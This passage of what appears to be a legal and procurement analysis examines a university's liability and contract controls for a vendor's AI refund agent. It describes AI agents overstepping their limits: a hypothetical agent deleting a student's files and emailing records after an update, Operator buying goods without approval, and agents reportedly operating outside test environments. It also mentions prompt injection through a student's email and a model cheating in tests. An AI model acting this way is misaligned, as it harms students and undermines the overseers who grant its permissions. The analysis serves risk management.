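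The proposed version would have covered more of the university's contract, because it also excluded deadlines, quality standards and similar terms typical between businesses (quoted in L&E Global's *DOL’s Proposed 2026 Independent Contractor Rule*). The 2024 rule had excluded only what a specific law or regulation required. The proposal also gave actual practice more weight than what a contract allows (Mayer Brown, 2026), so an unused clause would matter less than under §7.07.

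The rule has little direct effect on a tort claim. The Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026) limits it to wage, family-leave and farm-worker laws and does not change state law. Ogletree (2026), a law firm, adds that the department's rules on this subject don't bind courts. A university could cite the rule as evidence of how regulators think about control, but it probably wouldn't decide a case.

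Contract clauses written to comply with data law are more likely to make the vendor a legal agent than an employee. A promise to process data only on the university's instructions gives the university a continuing right to direct part of the work, and agency requires little control. A vendor that rewrites its standard terms to comply with the GDPR may therefore strengthen the argument that it is its customers' legal agent.

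### Whether any test covers the model's behaviour

Suppose an update makes the AI agent calculate every refund 10% too low. It still opens the same records, and the same companies receive them. The verdicts on all four legal tests stay the same, although thousands of students lose money. Likewise, a vendor could switch to a model that cheated far more often in Gray Swan's tests without changing any of the verdicts.

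The data tests come closest to covering the AI agent's behaviour because they apply to what happens to the records. If the agent finishes a difficult case by sending the student's file to an unapproved website, it may put the university in breach of both laws. Marking the case as resolved without ever paying the student would not affect either control test.

Agency law applies to the model only through the vendor. The university can order the vendor to correct the calculation, and if the vendor is the university's legal agent, it must take reasonable care in doing so. But the quality of the software doesn't determine whether the vendor is a legal agent.

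Chang's discussion of *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia, illustrates this. ChatGPT gave a journalist false information, which he recognised as false within about an hour and a half. In 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Chang's explanation is that the journalist wrote the prompt and judged the answer, so he hadn't handed any decision over to OpenAI. On that reasoning, OpenAI would not have been his legal agent even if the answer had been true.

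A vendor can satisfy every control test the university wants it to meet and still supply an AI agent that does its job badly, so the university has to set its own standards for accuracy and fair treatment.

### Contractual control without technical control

A sceptic could say that even the verdicts for B are too generous, because the university's control is nominal. The contract gives the university a right to decide which records the AI agent uses, but the vendor can only pass that decision on as settings and written instructions, and nobody can guarantee that a language model will follow an instruction. Chang considers the same objection to employers' control over hiring vendors, whose decision rules the employers can't inspect.

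The standard reply is that the law has long recognised rights over experts, such as lawyers, whose judgement the client can't direct. Chang cites *Quigley v. Rosenthal* (2003), in which a federal appeals court said that control over how the work is done is necessary only when someone claims that a legal agent is an employee.

This reply is convincing when applied to an agent's judgement, but less so when applied to limits on what it may do. A client who can't direct a lawyer's judgement can still tell her not to show the file to anyone. She will understand, and she could lose her licence if she disobeys. An AI agent given the same instruction may send the file out because a student's email contained an instruction to do so. The comparison with experts therefore applies to how the agent decides a difficult refund request, but it doesn't excuse the university if the agent opens medical notes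 that were off limits.

The university can meet the agency law test without technical control of the AI agent, because its right is against the vendor, a company that can understand an instruction and pay damages for ignoring it. Lack of technical control also doesn't protect the university from liability under respondeat superior if it has kept the right to direct the vendor's engineers.

Chang goes further and argues that the gap between agency and employment closes once unused rights count as control. On that view, every university that could audit and override its vendor would be close to employing it. The argument seems mistaken because, although both tests count unused rights, they require rights over different things. Hartz described the control that marks an employee as much more intrusive than the control that marks an agent. A right to check refunds, for example, gives the university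 no authority over how an engineer does her work.

The objection is strongest for the data tests, because the university has to make sure that its limits hold, and a credential that can't open medical notes does that better than any contract clause. But once an enrolment record is on the vendor's servers, no credential can stop the vendor from keeping it for ten years or training a model on it, so the university has to rely on the contract. Under arrangement A, the university can have excellent technical limits on what the vendor receives and still fail both data tests, because the vendor has never promised not to change how it uses those records.

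## Who is liable when the AI agent causes harm

A vendor can meet every control test the university cares about and still install a bad update. Who pays for the damage then depends mainly on what each student lost and where the student lives.

### The incident

Suppose that the university's US campus is in California and that it has a strong contract under arrangement B. The contract pins the model. The vendor must give ten days' notice of any other change, and the university can test the change and refuse it. In March 2027, the vendor gives notice of a release that rewrites the AI agent's standing instructions and adds a tool for tidying file storage. Nobody in the bursar's office reads the notice, and the vendor installs the release on a Friday evening. Over the weekend, the AI agent goes wrong in three ways:

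- It promises 400 students in California a $500 refund each, although the refund schedule gives them nothing. The promises add up to $200,000.
- It emails the records of 1,200 students, 900 in California and 300 in Madrid, to other students. Some of the records include medical certificates.
- It empties one Madrid student's folder in the university's file store. She had uploaded a certificate there for her refund, next to her family photographs.

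By noon on Saturday, the AI agent has sent 300 of the records, and a student writes to the bursar's office to report one. Nobody reads her message until Monday morning, when the university revokes the AI agent's credentials. One of those credentials allowed it to delete files, although it only needed to read them.

### Negligence by the university

The university is the obvious first defendant. Under California law, people and organisations must pay for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes this rule as an incentive to take precautions. A student who sues for negligence must prove that the university owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss that the law compensates.

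Her lawyer would look at how the university chose, configured and supervised the AI agent. The choice is probably defensible if the university checked test results and references before it signed. The configuration is much harder to defend, because the agent could delete students' files, which refund software doesn't need to do, and nothing limited how many attachments it could send in an hour. Supervision failed when the bursar's office ignored the notice, and again when it left Saturday's message unread.

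US courts often judge care by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula: failing to take a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss (B < PL). Suppose testing a release costs $1,500 in staff time, 2% of releases have a serious fault, and such a fault costs $300,000 on average. The expected loss is $6,000 per release, so skipping the test looks careless. Courts rarely have figures this neat, but the university could estimate its own from its inventory and refund records.

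The student must also show that the precaution would have prevented at least some of the harm. If the fault appeared only when hundreds of requests arrived at once, a test with ten dummy accounts would have missed it, so skipping the test did not cause the harm. The failure to read the message is easier to connect to the harm. If someone had revoked the credentials at noon on Saturday, 900 of the 1,200 records would have stayed where they were. The university had left the AI agent running all weekend with nobody able to stop it, which weakens any reply that its offices close at weekends.

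### Negligence by the vendor

The vendor wrote the new instructions, built the file-tidying tool and decided that both were ready. If its engineers skipped their usual tests, it was careless too. Its main defence is that it had no dealings with the students. This defence is weak for the deleted folder, because anyone who releases a tool that deletes files can foresee that it may delete the wrong ones. It is much stronger for the refunds, because US courts generally don't let people recover purely financial losses in negligence from a company they have no contract with.

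*Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) suggests a sensible way to divide the blame. The developer is responsible for the design and for any limits it said the AI agent would respect. The deployer is responsible for the task, the credentials, approving both, and supervising the agent. Under that division, the vendor is responsible for the deletion tool and the university for the permission to delete. A court could easily find both at fault.

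### California's ban on blaming the AI

In a California lawsuit, AB 316 prevents the university from arguing in its defence that the AI agent did all this by itself. The ban, in California *Civil Code section 1714.46*, also applies to the vendor and the model developer. The bill's author was thinking of cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), but the bill's wording also covers a refund desk.

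The statute changes less than its critics feared. The committee knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully, and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. The student still has to prove every element of her claim. The enacted text expressly preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, although two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried that courts would exclude all evidence of how an AI system behaved.

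The university may still argue that the vendor's update caused the deletion, because this blames a company and not the software. It may also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI agent did, although this comes close to the forbidden defence of blaming the software. A court could distinguish the two defences by asking only whether the general type of accident was foreseeable, as misdirected email clearly is.

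Comparative fault mostly matters between the defendants. Suppose a California student lost her files and a jury found the vendor 60% at fault and the university 40%. Each would be liable to her for all her economic loss, such as a data-recovery bill, but only for its own share of her distress. The law firm Baker McKenzie advises companies throughout the supply chain to document who is responsible for what, because such evidence remains relevant under the statute.

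AB 316 can also help the university. If the university sues the vendor in California, the vendor can't use the software's autonomy as a defence either.

### The $200,000 in promises

The university may have to honour the promise to a student who reasonably relied on it. Suppose 160 of the 400 students dropped a course because of the email. Their refunds come to $80,000, and a student whose graduation slips by a term may claim more. The other 240 had already dropped their courses, so the university has a good chance of withdrawing its offers to them, worth $120,000, if it acts quickly.

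A student who had tricked the AI agent into making the offer would be in a far weaker position. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how users manipulated a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot in December 2023 into offering a vehicle worth about $70,000 for $1. The chatbot told one of them that the offer was legally binding. The university's students did not manipulate the agent, and $500 is a believable refund.

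A German ruling from June 2026 suggests that a line at the bottom of each email saying that AI can make mistakes would give the university little protection. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reports that the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google argued that users can check the answers and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities.

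The ruling doesn't bind courts in California or Spain, and Schneier leaves open whether it will stand. Google also built the system that wrote its summaries, while the university only rents one. But an email from the bursar's office about a student's own refund is at least as much the university's statement as a search summary is Google's. A specific notice that refunds need confirmation would protect the university better than a general warning about AI. Canadian courts may soon add to the law on this point, because the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

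The students have little reason to sue the vendor, which promised them nothing and caused them only financial loss. The university can try to recover the $80,000 from the vendor, but that claim depends on their contract and any liability cap in it.

### The misdirected records

Each of the 900 California students has to find a legal ground and then prove a loss. FERPA gives them no right to sue. The traditional privacy claim for public disclosure of private facts is weak because each record went to one stranger, not to the public. California's constitution protects privacy even against private organisations, but only against serious invasions, and an accidental email to a single classmate may not be serious enough. That leaves negligence, where a student who lost a job offer because of her medical certificate has a measurable loss, but one who was only embarrassed may recover nothing.

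The 300 students in Madrid can claim compensation for distress from the university, and possibly the vendor, under Article 82 of the GDPR, even though the same email may not support a claim in California.

Product liability law won't fill the gap, even in Europe, because the EU's new rules don't treat a privacy infringement as damage in itself. They do cover medically recognised harm to psychological health, so a student whose leaked certificate led to a diagnosed illness might have a claim.

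### The deleted folder and "manufacturer's control"

The student who lost her photographs has the simplest claim against the vendor, because she may not have to prove that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage that their defective products cause, without proof of fault. The Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, counts software as a product, including software that a company hosts and rents out, so the vendor is a manufacturer. The student has to prove that the AI agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and most people would expect a refund system not to delete their photographs.

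Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first put the product on the market. This defence would have helped the vendor, because the AI agent worked properly until March. The new Directive removes it when the defect comes from software, including an update, that was within the *manufacturer's control*.

A manufacturer has control in this sense when it adds a component or modifies the product, or authorises someone else to do so. Being able to supply software updates or upgrades, directly or through another company, is also enough. Unlike a kettle, which leaves its maker's control once the shop has it, a rented AI agent stays within the vendor's control for as long as the vendor can update it, which is normally the entire subscription.

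The vendor keeps control even if the university pins a version, because the vendor could still supply an update. A manufacturer is also liable when a product becomes unsafe because it failed to supply a safety update, but not when it supplied the update and the product's owner didn't install it. So if the university refuses a release that would have fixed a known deletion fault, the vendor can argue that it isn't liable, and the student has a stronger negligence claim against the university.

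The university's carelessness with the credential doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the student, because another party's contribution to the harm doesn't lower the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The vendor also can't rely on a contract term that excludes this liability. If the vendor refuses a court order to disclose its logs, the court presumes that the product was defective.

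### Which losses the Directive covers

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so the university can't use it to recover its own losses. It covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial losses such as the mistaken refunds. The vendor is therefore strictly liable only for the smallest of the three harms, not for the $200,000 or the 1,200 records.

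Her family photographs qualify, but translations she had done for paying clients would not. Her essays are probably covered, since studying is not a profession, but the Directive has no special rule for students.

She must also have lost something that a court can value. A summary for businesses, *EU product liability directive 101 chart*, points out that there may be no material loss if she can recover the data at no cost, and that compensation for non-material harm depends on national law. A good backup would therefore end most of her claim, provided the AI agent couldn't delete it too. Brinsa notes that the backups at PocketOS were close to the data the AI agent deleted. If a specialist can restore the folder for €400, she can claim that amount, because the new Directive dropped the old €500 minimum for damage to property. Spanish law determines whether she can claim anything for the sentimental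 value of photographs that nobody can restore.

The injured person may also have other defendants to sue. The model developer is liable as the maker of a component if the model was defective. If the vendor has no base in the EU, she can also claim against its authorised representative or the importer. A university that signs a contract in California and uses the AI agent in Madrid should check who the importer is, because a claimant might argue that the university is.

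### Start date and national law

The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Member states must put the Directive into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The student would sue under Spain's implementing law, because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on a private company. If Spain were late, its courts would have to interpret its existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible. The university's lawyers should check Spain's text for its start date and any optional rules it has adopted. For example, member states can decide whether manufacturers may use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

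An AI agent that the vendor first supplied in autumn 2026 falls under the old rules. But the Directive's recitals treat a product as new when a software update substantially modifies it. The March release changed the instructions and gave the AI agent a tool that can delete files, so there is a good argument that the new rules now apply to it.

### Product liability in the United States

A product liability claim would be much less certain if the student had kept her folder at the California campus. Haykel explains that US jurisdictions have typically classed standalone software as a service, so it falls outside the strict rules for products. Successful claims tend to involve physical machines. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, the first such verdict against a maker of automated cars.

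Courts are beginning to treat some AI software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a child's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court accepted that the app could be a product because the claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. A claim that a file-tidying tool deleted the wrong folder would also concern design, which helps the student. But *Garcia* involved a death, and a court may hesitate to extend the same protection to lost files, especially if it doesn't regard data as property.

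The model developer is harder to hold liable. Under the usual US rule on component parts, the maker of a sound component isn't liable for a faulty product that someone else builds with it, unless the maker took a substantial part in integrating the component. Baker McKenzie expects the rules on defects, components and warnings to matter in California cases about AI agents. If the model only followed the vendor's new instructions to tidy up, the component rule would probably protect its developer.

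### When the university counts as the maker

Under the Directive, a deployer becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others or puts it into service. A modification is substantial if EU or national safety rules class it as such. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not covered by the manufacturer's risk assessment and also creates or increases a hazard.

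Ordinary configuration under arrangement B doesn't meet this test, because the university is using the product as the vendor intended when it enters its refund schedule or connects a vendor-approved tool. The university would be at greater risk if it bypassed the vendor's filters and turned the refund desk into a counselling service.

Arrangement C is the clearest case, because if the university retrains an open-weight model, adds its own tools and opens the result to students, it has probably become the manufacturer. A private university that charges fees seems to have only a weak argument that it isn't carrying on a commercial activity. The model's developer may have no liability, because the Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) says that open models make it even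 harder to decide who should pay, but in the university's case they probably make it easier, since the student may have nobody else to sue.

### Deployer duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by their level of risk. Regulators enforce it mainly through fines, and it doesn't give students a separate right to compensation, but a breach could help a student prove carelessness. Article 26 requires anyone who deploys a *high-risk* system to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

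Article 26 probably doesn't apply to a refund desk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses in education covers things such as admissions, grading and exam monitoring. If it did apply, the university would have breached most of these duties, since nobody watched the AI agent and nobody had the authority to stop it on a Saturday. The duties would apply if the university let the same AI agent rank applicants.

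These duties also haven't started yet, because the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, including those in education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. A deployer should still check the consolidated text before relying on these dates, in case they change again.

Hennis explains that, under Article 25, a deployer can take over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A university that rebrands the vendor's refund desk as its own "Student Assistant" takes on no extra duties under Article 25, but it might if it rebranded an admissions tool.

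### Harms for which nobody is liable

Suppose the vendor had tested the release thoroughly, and the university had tested it again and limited every credential, but the AI agent still emailed the 900 California records to the wrong students. If nobody was negligent, no employee committed a tort, and a product liability claim is doubtful, the students might have no one to sue. This could plausibly happen. Haykel describes how OpenAI's Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his approval, despite safeguards meant to prevent such purchases, and warns that harm can occur without grossly negligent design.

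The law professor Gabriel Weil warns of a similar gap in hacking law. He told Bloomberg that an AI agent could do things that would be crimes for a human, "and yet no one could ..." (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made the same point to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*).

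Weil's warning is convincing for an AI agent that breaks into a system against everyone's wishes, but the quotation overstates the gap. Civil negligence claims remain available whenever somebody was careless. The hacking statute can also apply to companies that design an AI agent to enter a site without permission. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which a court ordered the developer of an AI browser to stop accessing an online marketplace through customers' accounts, though the order is on hold pending an appeal.

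### The position of the FTC

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that holding AI's creators liable is the best way to guarantee safety. On 25 September, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, rejected the idea that AI agents "break loose" with wills of their own. He said that when companies had described systems as beyond human control, audit trails later showed that the systems were following instructions. According to Zweifel-Keegan, news reports confirmed within days that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR over AI agents that had operated outside their test environments.

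Ferguson emphasised audit trails in conference remarks, which are not legally binding. Zweifel-Keegan therefore somewhat overstates their effect in thinking that they create a de facto federal standard for logs. The remarks also don't fit the incident perfectly, because the new instructions told the AI agent to tidy files, but nobody told it to erase a student's photographs or promise her classmates money. Ferguson's approach is most useful for deciding whose instructions and permissions to examine.

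The FTC poses a greater legal risk to the vendor than to the university, because its authority generally covers for-profit businesses and most private US universities are non-profit.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap in hacking law with their AI Agent Accountability Act. They announced it on 1 October 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems. According to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its AI agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face the same liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

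The bill would barely affect the university, because none of the three harms involved breaking into a system and the university did not know that the AI agent would cause damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) summarises the bill as imposing liability for reckless design and deployment. Ignoring one notice, as the university did, is probably careless but not reckless.

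Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which she released as a discussion draft on 7 October, would go further against developers. According to Stanciuc, it would hold them responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. The Act could therefore help the 900 California students in the version of the incident where everyone was careful. That would depend largely on whether "developer" includes a vendor that builds on another company's model, and on whether exposing a record counts as harm.

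Other proposals would put duties on deployers as well. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) describes the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill. Under the bill, a deployer could be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent. The university would welcome that rule, since it would move most of the litigation to the vendor. The same firm's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) covers a discussion draft from March that would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm has suggested strict liability for both, but only for serious physical injury or death.

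None of these proposals was law when Trahan released her draft, and accounts differ on whether Hawley and Murphy had formally introduced theirs. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. A deployer should therefore plan around existing law and check the status of each bill when it renews its contract.

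### Likely defendants

The table returns to the original incident, in which both the university and the vendor were careless. It lists the most likely defendant first.

| Harm | Who can sue | Likely defendants | Main ground | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund promises that students acted on | 160 students | University | Contract or negligent misrepresentation | The student should have noticed the mistake |
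| Refund promises that nobody acted on | 240 students | University | Contract, but weak | The student gave nothing in return and didn't rely on the offer |
| Cost of honouring the promises | University | Vendor | Their contract | A liability cap; the university ignored the notice |
| Records of California students | 900 students | University, then vendor | Negligence | No loss that a court will compensate |
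| Records of Madrid students | 300 students | University and vendor | Article 82 of the GDPR | The defendant was not responsible in any way |
| Deleted folder in Madrid | The student | Vendor, then university; model developer if the model was defective | Product liability against the vendor and model developer; negligence against the university | She can recover the files free of charge, or used them for work |
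| The same deletion in California | The student | University and vendor | Negligence; product liability is uncertain | Software is a service, and lost data isn't property damage |

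## Contract terms and routines that secure control and recover losses

In the March incident, the university had ten days' notice of the update and a right to refuse it, but neither helped because nobody read the notice. A control clause works only if a named person uses it and the university can tell when it has failed. If the controls fail anyway, other clauses determine how much of the loss the university can pass on to the vendor.

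### A clause, a routine and a warning sign for each lever

The table lists contract terms that give a university powers it usually lacks under a vendor's standard contract. Data protection law and FERPA already require some of these terms. The time limits are suggestions for a refund desk.

| Lever | Contract term | Routine | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Ten business days' notice of any change to instructions, tools, filters or model; a right to refuse it or delay it by 30 days | Two named people share a mailbox for notices and answer each one | The release number in the log changes and there is no answer on file |
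| Pinned version | Exact model ID and release number, with a retirement date; vendor forwards the model developer's notices within two days | Weekly check of the ID in the log; test of the replacement before the retirement date | An unfamiliar ID, or a retirement date a month away with no tested replacement |
| Subcontractors | Full list, 30 days' notice of additions, and a right to object or leave without penalty | Compare each new list with the last one | Student data reaches a company that isn't on the list |
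| Reuse of data | No training or product research on student data; no optional data sharing | Written confirmation of the vendor's settings every term | A new feature draws on old student messages |
| Logs | Complete weekly export in a common format | Match a sample with the university's payment and access records | A refund with no entry in the vendor's log |
| Audit | A right to test the live service and inspect records | One inspection a year and one after each serious incident | The vendor answers a specific question with a general certificate |
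| Stopping a task | A contact who answers at all hours and halts the AI agent within 15 minutes | A weekend drill on a dummy account every term | The university's own logs show an action after the halt |
| Exit | Export of logs and settings, 90 days of continued service, then deletion | A yearly trial export; staff process ten refunds by hand | Nobody can open the export or remember the manual procedure |

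No vendor can keep a pinned model past the model developer's retirement date, so the clause on retirement dates mainly gives the organisation time to test. A vendor that waits a month before forwarding a 60-day notice uses up half of that time.

A vendor's choice of settings or model can also weaken a promise about data. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid it to train models on business customers' content, but its *Service Specific Terms* let a customer switch on a setting that permits training. Anthropic may also retain and review the inputs and outputs of certain "Covered Models", even if it had agreed to shorter retention. Anthropic's customer is usually the vendor, so the university needs a clause that forbids the vendor to switch on the setting and requires notice before it moves to a Covered Model.

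Companies that sell several connected products may leave customers to track how data moves between them. For example, customers who use Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing AI agents, must judge whether the data flows between its services meet their compliance needs. For student records, Troutman Pepper Locke, a US law firm, considers a promise to "comply with FERPA" inadequate on its own. Its recommendations include a contract term requiring the vendor to refer outside requests for records, including subpoenas, to the university.

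Weekly exports protect the university when it leaves a vendor. Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026) gives departing customers 30 days to ask for their data. A student who dropped a course in October may not dispute her refund until spring, and by then the vendor may have deleted the only full record of what happened.

An AI agent needs testing even if its vendor supplies an audit report. The services agreement OpenAI published in May 2025 entitled customers to a copy of its latest independent audit report once a year. That audit covered security, and a vendor could pass a security audit while its agent miscalculated refunds. The university may also need permission to run its own tests, because Salesforce's agreement forbids accessing the services to monitor their "availability, performance or functionality".

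### An update routine in six steps

The following routine would have given the university several chances to catch the March release:

1. The vendor sends notice, and one of the two named people acknowledges it. Under the contract, silence counts as refusal, so an unread email stops the update. The vendor may install an urgent security fix at once if it explains the fix the same day.
2. The vendor supplies the old and new instructions, tools, permissions, filters, model ID and subcontractors side by side. A file-tidying tool would have stood out, since refunds don't require one.
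3. The university runs the same 300 invented requests on both versions and checks the answers against its refund schedule. Some requests are deliberately awkward, such as a student who pleads for an exception or an uploaded form that contains a hidden instruction.
4. The new version handles 5% of live requests for a week, on working days only. Staff approve every refund and every attachment before it goes out.
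5. A manager in the bursar's office approves the release in writing and files the test results.
6. The vendor keeps the old version ready for 30 days and restores it within an hour if the university asks.

Rollback restores an earlier version of the software but can't recall a sent email or recover a deleted file. It also becomes impossible once the model developer retires the old model, so the university should still be able to process refunds by hand.

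Someone should check for changes in the contract terms as well as the software. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists 23 dated sets of changes to its product terms between September 2025 and September 2026. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, reports that several of the June changes were unannounced. Microsoft described a change to its acceptable-use policy that month as an update "for clarity", but SAMexpert found three new prohibitions in it. The vendor's summary is therefore a poor substitute for comparing the new text with a saved copy. However, Microsoft fixes its terms for the length of a subscription, except for new features, so many of these changes apply to existing customers only at renewal.

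### Why a small test can miss a rare failure

Suppose the new release sends a record to the wrong student in 1% of requests. Each test run then has a 99% chance of avoiding this error, so the chance that 100 independent runs all avoid it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 runs, it falls to about 5%. In general, if the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

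| Test runs | Chance of no failure if the true rate is 5% | If it is 1% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | Almost zero | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | Almost zero | 37% |
| 3,000 | Almost zero | Almost zero | 5% |

As a rule of thumb, *n* runs without a failure are good evidence (at the usual 95% level) that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean runs therefore suggest a rate below 1%. An AI agent that handles 4,000 requests a term could still misdirect almost 40 records.

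The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real requests. Running ten requests thirty times each gives 300 runs but covers only ten situations. It shows whether the AI agent's answers to the same request vary, but very little about how the agent handles other kinds of request. The university should also send its test requests in one burst to catch faults that appear only under heavy load.

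Comparing two versions is harder than spotting a bad one. If the old version fails in three of 300 runs and the new one in six, the difference could easily be chance. Regardless of the failure rate, the university should block a release after even one serious error, such as a misdirected record, until the vendor has explained it.

The limited release won't find many rare faults either. At 4,000 requests over a 15-week term, 5% of a week's requests is about 13, which gives only a 12% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a hundred requests. The main benefit is that a fault reaches few students before somebody notices. Permanent limits on refunds and on attachments per hour are useful for the same reason, since they reduce the damage from faults that no test has found.

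### What AI companies' published terms provide

Published terms rarely support such a routine. The terms matter even if the university rents its AI agent from a small vendor, because the vendor is often a customer of one of these companies and can't easily promise the university more than that company has promised it.

OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 promised notice only of updates that materially reduced the service's functionality. A customer then had five business days to choose to leave, followed by 30 days' written notice. If OpenAI emailed the notice on 23 December, the five days could run out before the bursar's office reopened in January. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, a version of the agreement dated 1 December 2025 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its automated summary of OpenAI's tracked terms still gives a liability cap of twelve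 months' payments.

Salesforce promises not to reduce overall functionality materially. If it breaks that promise, the customer's only remedy is to terminate and get a refund of prepaid fees, and the customer must first give Salesforce 30 days to fix the problem. Microsoft reserves a right to make "commercially reasonable changes" to its online services, so the software can change even while the contract terms stay fixed. Google is more generous when it discontinues a service. It must give 12 months' notice, according to ConductAtlas's summary of Google Cloud's terms of 12 October 2026.

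The table covers caps and indemnities. A liability cap is the most that one party must pay the other under the contract. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses or liabilities. In the table, these mostly come from claims by outsiders.

| Company and date of terms | Cap on its liability | Claims its indemnity covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 (since replaced) | Payments in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Intellectual property |
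| Anthropic, June 2025 | Fees in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities | Intellectual property |
| Salesforce, June 2026 | Payments in the previous 12 months for the service that caused the loss | Intellectual property |
| Microsoft, 2026 | In the customer's separate licensing agreement | Intellectual property, including outputs if the customer kept the safety systems on |

The date for Anthropic's terms comes from ConductAtlas. All four indemnities would help if a photographer claimed that the AI agent had copied her picture into an email, but none would help if a student's medical certificate went to a classmate.

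Protection is even weaker for pre-release products. Anthropic gives no indemnity for beta services and limits its liability for them to the lesser of $1,000 and twelve months' fees. OpenAI also excludes beta services from its indemnities, and an April 2026 list from Google Cloud (2026) covers only generally available versions of the models it names. The university should forbid its vendor from using beta models or features for live refunds.

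These limits are common in software contracts. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites data from the contract-analysis company TermScout showing that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, compared with 81% of online software vendors generally. Only 38% of AI vendors cap the customer's liability, compared with 44% of online software vendors. The gaps are fairly small, so AI vendors seem to have mostly kept the software industry's terms. But those terms suit an AI agent badly because, unlike most software, it can make $200,000 of promises in a weekend.

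### Who takes responsibility for the AI agent's actions

Several companies now explicitly assign responsibility for AI agents. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give OpenAI's agentic features. They must provide suitable oversight and are responsible for the actions these features take on their behalf, including any purchases. Microsoft makes customers responsible for the design and use of the AI agents they create, including those built from its templates. Anthropic's customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts. According to ConductAtlas, Google extended its customers' indemnity in October to cover breaches that involve AI agents.

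This allocation is reasonable for a task and a credential the university chose, but much less so for an update it never saw. A fairer clause would make the vendor responsible for every change it makes to the software. Baker McKenzie recommends periodic reviews as the AI agent's uses change.

Whether a negotiated clause takes effect can depend on which document contains it. OpenAI's service terms override a customer's main agreement if the two conflict, so a negotiated clause on AI agents should expressly take priority over the service terms. Salesforce's order form prevails over its main agreement, but anything the customer adds to its own purchase order is void.

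In its agreement, Salesforce denies any agency relationship but promises that AI features will process customer data only on the customer's documented instructions. That promise could help a customer argue that Salesforce is its legal agent.

### How much of the $200,000 the university can recover

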